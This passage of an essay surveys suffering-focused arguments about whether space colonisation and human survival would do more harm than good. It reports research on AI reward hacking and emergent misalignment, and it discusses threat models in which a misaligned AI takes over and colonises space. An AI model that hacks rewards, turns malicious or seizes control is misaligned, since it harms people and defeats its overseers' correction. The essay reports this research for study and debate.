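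Caviola and Saad then asked participants to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040. In the median forecast, digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one's creation. Welfare capacity is how well or badly a being's life can go, so a high figure could mean great happiness or great misery. Participants also rated the net welfare of all digital minds after ten years on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4, just above the neutral point of 4. A fifth of those who answered expected a negative balance.

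The answers about whether people would create digital minds intentionally may matter more. The case for optimism is stronger if they would, because people who create feeling minds deliberately are more likely to consider how those minds feel. But the median participant expected people to create only 37 percent of digital minds on purpose, and many answers were near 0 or 100 percent. Participants also expected the public to greatly underestimate how much these minds could enjoy or suffer.

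The survey measured opinion, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Ten years is also too short to tell us much about space colonisation. The question about net welfare didn't specify how to weigh suffering against happiness, so someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness could accept everything the optimists predicted and still call the outcome bad.

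### What the "Better Futures" essays assume

Some recent work on the far future barely addresses whether good would outweigh bad. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, argues that a future can avoid catastrophe and still fall far short of its potential. In one model, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of a future as the product of several factors, which might include happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the average future achieves 1/32 of the maximum value, or about 3 percent.

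This matches DiGiovanni's view that a very good future needs many things to go right. But the model multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so no future in it can be worse than extinction, which the essays score at zero. The online response *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a major mistake, because we could easily produce futures of negative value. MacAskill says that the series is mainly about improving good futures, and that risks of vast suffering also deserve serious attention. The 3 percent figure is therefore not evidence that the average future would be good.

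MacAskill and Moorhouse consider views that cap the value of good things and count bad things separately. On a natural version of such a view, a future that used just one part in 10²² of all resources for bad ends would achieve less than half of its potential, even if good and bad things otherwise had equal weight.

Allowing for doubt about which moral theory is right, MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things such as happiness. MacAskill also expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. This is one reason MacAskill leans, without much confidence, towards making good futures better over preventing vast suffering. But a missed chance adds no happiness to the world, so we can't infer from the number of missed chances whether a future would hold enough happiness to outweigh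 its suffering at those weights.

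## Whether human extinction would reduce suffering, and what to do instead

Even if space colonisation would do more harm than good, human extinction would reduce suffering only if what came afterwards contained less of it than a future with humans. Wild animals would survive most disasters that killed every human, and they would go on starving and falling ill. The philosopher David Pearce, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, points out that only humans or their successors have the technical ability to end this suffering.

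DiGiovanni counts the prospect of helping wild animals among the best suffering-focused reasons to want humanity to survive, but thinks the danger of spreading wildlife outweighs it. A one-in-a-million chance that humans will stock a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife, or run simulations on the same scale, would add one Earth's worth of suffering animals in expectation. To offset that, humans would have to relieve the suffering of every wild animal on this planet, and DiGiovanni expects strong opposition to intervening in nature, even from many vegans.

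### If others colonised space instead

Other beings might also settle the region of space that humans would have settled. Suppose that human colonisation would cause one unit of suffering. If humanity dies out, others colonise space with probability p and cause x units, so the expected suffering is px. Preventing extinction then reduces suffering if px is greater than 1, which means that

x > 1/p.

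DiGiovanni uses this condition to reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who argue that anyone pessimistic about human colonisation should be even more pessimistic about the alternatives. The others must cause more than twice as much suffering as humans would if p is 0.5, and more than ten times as much if p is 0.1.

Nobody knows p. Some scientists think planets like Earth are extremely rare, while some models of how civilisations spread imply that other civilisations will probably arrive. Another intelligent species might take millions of years to evolve on Earth, and extraterrestrials might take billions to get here. By then less of the universe would be within reach, so they would do less damage.

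Tomasik worked through an example. Counting only suffering, suppose that colonisation guided by human values is worth −0.5 and colonisation by extraterrestrials is worth −1, because humans are more compassionate. Then x is 2, and human colonisation is the lesser evil if p is above 0.5. But humans might lose control to a rogue AI, or to competition that rewards ruthlessness. If there is a 50 percent chance of this, and the result would be as bad as colonisation by extraterrestrials, colonisation from Earth is worth

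0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75,

and p must exceed 0.75. Tomasik suspects that 50 percent is too low. At 80 percent, p would have to exceed 0.9.

Extraterrestrials could lose control of their technology too. In a second version, Tomasik gives both civilisations a 50 percent chance of producing a rogue AI and writes H for the value of what it would do. Colonisation from Earth is then worth 0.5H − 0.25, and leaving space to others is worth p(0.5H − 0.5). Human colonisation is better if

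p > (H − 0.5)/(H − 1).

If a rogue AI would cause no suffering (H = 0), p must exceed 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.75 if H is −1 and to 0.9 if H is −4. The worse a rogue AI would be, the less human compassion matters, because most of the expected harm comes from the AI, regardless of who builds it. Tomasik finds it hard to defend a p above 0.75 when we know so little about why we have seen no other civilisations.

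Humans might also cause more suffering than the beings who replaced them. Tomasik thinks we are probably kinder than the average civilisation, though partly because we judge kindness by the morals we grew up with. But human colonists would tend to create minds like their own, which are more likely to suffer in ways we recognise.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model allows for something similar. They assume that others would achieve a worse ratio of good to bad but also create less of both. Suppose humans would create 3 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and others would create half as much in total, with half the ratio of happiness to suffering. The others would then create 1.2 units of happiness and 0.8 of suffering. For someone who counts only suffering, x is 0.8, and no probability can satisfy the condition.

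### Misaligned AI as a replacement

The calculation changes if a misaligned AI kills humanity. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so such an AI would probably colonise space whatever its goals. That puts p close to 1. Preventing the takeover then reduces suffering if the AI would cause more suffering than humans would.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think colonisation guided by human values would be preferable on nearly all moral views. Gloor gives a reason for suffering-focused people to agree. An AI that didn't care about suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest gain, whereas a compassionate one would run fewer or cruder simulations and accept slightly less efficient robots. But Gloor notes that humans value creating minds that can feel, so an AI that shared our values might create many of them and overlook how some fare.

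DiGiovanni tentatively thinks misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans. Tomasik thinks it could cause more or less. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might run subroutines that suffer. Some misaligned AIs would be much worse than one with humane goals, while others, perhaps those designed to minimise something, might cause less suffering.

These estimates are too close together, and too speculative, to show whether preventing an AI takeover would by itself reduce suffering. But alignment research can also influence what a surviving civilisation does with its AI. Gloor thinks this research is probably good on suffering-focused views, strongly so if researchers take care to avoid the worst failures, but roughly neutral or slightly positive if they pay those failures little attention. The main worry is still an AI that is almost aligned, so Gloor favours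 systems that people can correct after they are built, and advises against writing a complete account of human values into early designs. A first powerful system might instead be limited to preventing an arms race while people work out what to do next.

### Option value and rescue missions

Some people argue that humanity should survive because our descendants will be wiser. If they conclude that colonising space would be wrong, they can choose not to do it, whereas extinction would remove that choice. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled this benefit, which they call option value. When the value of the future had a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9, the option was worth only 0.07.

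The option is worth so little because the people most likely to use it are those whose colonisation would do the least harm. In one of their examples, on a suffering-focused view, colonisation has a value of −100 under indifferent rulers and −10 under good ones. Good rulers who came to share that view would not colonise, which raises the value from −10 to 0. Indifferent rulers would colonise anyway, so the value stays at −100. If both kinds of ruler are equally likely, the option raises the expected value only from −55 to −50.

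Humans might also find and help beings already suffering elsewhere, on what Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess there is a 20 percent chance that the universe is already full of beings or things we would care about. They assume that, if it is, future altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on reducing the harm already there. They also assume that people will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on anti-altruistic ones, such as cruelty. On these assumptions, the expected share of all resources spent on either aim would be about 5 percent for relieving suffering and 2.5 percent for creating it.

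DiGiovanni considers 40 to 1 too optimistic, since people who think they are doing good by spreading life may increase suffering. At DiGiovanni's upper limit of 10 to 1, about 4.5 percent of the resources would relieve suffering and 10 percent would create it. The two amounts are equal at 21 to 1, and nobody can estimate the real ratio precisely enough to say whether it is higher or lower. The calculation also assumes that what people do for their own benefit has no net effect on suffering, so it leaves out factory farming and its future equivalents, which worry suffering-focused writers more than deliberate cruelty does.

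### Why these writers reject causing extinction

Gloor, Pearce and Tomasik all doubt that reducing extinction risk clearly reduces suffering, though Gloor makes an exception for the risk from AI. None of them recommends causing extinction. Tomasik's main reason is that suffering reducers can achieve more by cooperating. Many people want humanity to survive and explore space, and those who develop the technology will probably end up with most of the power. A small group is very unlikely to stop them, but it might persuade them to avoid spreading wildlife or running simulations full of suffering. A one-in-ten chance of preventing a tenth of future suffering prevents ten times as much suffering in expectation as a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing all of it.

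Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the most successful strategies were never the first to betray. Tomasik argues that suffering reducers likewise should not be the first to betray people who want to colonise space, though he would allow temporary retaliation if the other side refused to compromise. Violence would also discredit the cause. He notes that critics of technology are still hurt by comparisons with the Unabomber, and fears that "suffering reducer" could become a term of abuse.

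DiGiovanni adds that we should be unsure which moral view is right. This uncertainty counts strongly against trying to cause extinction, which would be wrong under most moral theories based on duties or rights, while working on something other than preventing extinction would not be. It doesn't automatically favour working to prevent extinction, because people who weigh happiness and suffering equally should also take suffering-focused views seriously.

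An attempt to cause extinction might also cause a catastrophe that humanity survives. Gloor estimates a roughly 80 to 93 percent chance that a large pandemic or nuclear war would only delay space colonisation. At 90 percent, such a catastrophe would increase expected suffering if the recovered civilisation caused at least 12 percent more suffering than ours would have. Gloor, like Vinding, thinks the survivors would more likely than not do worse.

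Even so, Gloor leans towards thinking that, on suffering-focused views alone, preventing these catastrophes would do slightly more harm than good because it makes colonisation more likely. The case against causing extinction therefore depends heavily on cooperation and moral uncertainty. Those reasons are strong in practice, but a critic could object that cooperation is a strategic reason and might not restrain someone who expected to succeed.

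### Who bears the risk

*Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) draws on the ethics of risk, the study of when it is wrong to expose others to danger, rather than starting from total happiness or suffering. Exposing people to a risk is especially hard to justify if the possible harm is extreme, they haven't consented and someone else would benefit. It is harder still if the benefit is "pure", meaning it doesn't reduce anything bad. We may drive a little less carefully to get an injured stranger to hospital before their pain becomes chronic, but we shouldn't endanger pedestrians in the same way just to make someone's pleasure more intense.

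Knutsson thinks efforts to fill space with happy people have all these faults. Future people cannot consent, and most victims of a terrible future would not have existed in a good one, so they would never have had a chance at the happiness that was meant to justify the risk.

Knutsson thinks involuntary extinction is bad in much the same way as any other mass death, so ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die. Measures to prevent extinction should generally also reduce the risk of vast, severe suffering, or at least not increase it. Preventing major wars meets this standard.

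The standard's implications are less clear for a vaccine that would save everyone alive but also keep space colonisation possible. If Knutsson's rule counted against the vaccine, it would conflict with treating mass death as the disaster it is. The rule holds only "generally", so it allows exceptions, but Knutsson doesn't say how to weigh billions of present lives against a small increase in a vast future risk. Critics could also object that most people think having a child is often permissible, even though it exposes someone to serious harm without their consent.

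### Why the worst cases come first

Even if suffering reducers shouldn't try to prevent the future, they can try to change it. Gloor compares two futures to show where they might start. In "business as usual", life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is today, with its poverty, disease and factory farms. In "astronomical suffering", a vast population spreads through space and has little or no happiness. Nine tenths of its members suffer moderately and the rest suffer intensely.

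Suppose business as usual and a future of astronomical suffering each have a 10 percent chance, and that the first contains one unit of suffering and the second a billion. A project that would turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise prevents 0.1 units of expected suffering. A project that would cut the chance of astronomical suffering from 10 percent to 9 prevents ten million. Someone who values happiness highly might instead try to create a paradise across many galaxies, but for someone who cares mainly about suffering, the worst futures matter far more.

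The comparison shows how much a one-point reduction in the risk would be worth, but not whether anyone can achieve one or how. Stopping a future in which 99 percent of people flourish and 1 percent suffer would prevent the suffering but also all the happiness. Gloor recommends solutions that remove the suffering and keep the happiness, because people with almost any values can support them.

### Current programmes

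The Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* page takes a similar approach. The group's priority is reducing suffering, but it also recognises other values and emphasises cooperation with people who hold them. Both of its current research programmes are about AI.

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how language models develop malicious traits. It groups traits that tend to occur together into "personas" and is most concerned about spite, sadism and a desire to punish. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers contributed to the discovery of "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can become malicious in unrelated situations. Later work by the group found that training on examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, can have the same effect. In another case, the effect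 occurred even though the training data contained no misaligned behaviour.

The group also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so the model is less likely to show it when the instruction is absent. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that this could prevent the wider misalignment that reward hacking causes. But *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a newer publication listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), is about a problem with interpreting tests of the remedy. A model may tie what it learns to the exact training prompts, in which case a test without them can make the remedy look more effective than it is.

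In work unpublished as of the 2025 review, the group also tested whether training on certain games makes AI systems spiteful. In a constant-sum game, one player's gain is always another's loss, so a system trained on such games might learn to favor outcomes in which others lose, even when it gains nothing.

The other programme deals with conflict between AI systems. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two rivals could bargain as hard as before but agree to hold a lottery if talks fail, with the same odds as the war they would otherwise have fought. Each side would keep its chance of winning without suffering the harm of a war. The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun drafting policies to encourage AI companies to build systems that use such methods, and is studying when efforts to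 promote them could backfire.

The Center for Reducing Suffering, which has about three full-time staff, is turning towards AI and space governance, but so far it has mainly been deciding what to study and finding people to study it. In 2026 it published a list of open questions on both subjects and launched an essay contest on space expansion and future suffering. A working group on s-risks and AI governance will start in January 2027, and the organisation is trying to raise $100,000 by March to hire one or two researchers.

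Nobody has shown that any of this work reduces s-risks. The persona experiments show that training can make current models more or less malicious, which is useful evidence about one possible cause. They don't show whether the same methods would work on much more powerful systems, or how likely a malicious AI is to gain control of large parts of space. The case for safe Pareto improvements is mostly theoretical and depends on AI systems using them. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that plausible interventions, including its own, might make things worse, and is developing ways to check for this before acting.

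The Center for Reducing Suffering has published essays on the wider problem of "long-term cluelessness", our inability to tell whether an action's distant effects will be good or bad overall. One response is to look for nearer goals that people with different values can share. Knutsson suggests helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences. That would relieve suffering now and might discourage future wars, including ones fought with far more destructive technology.
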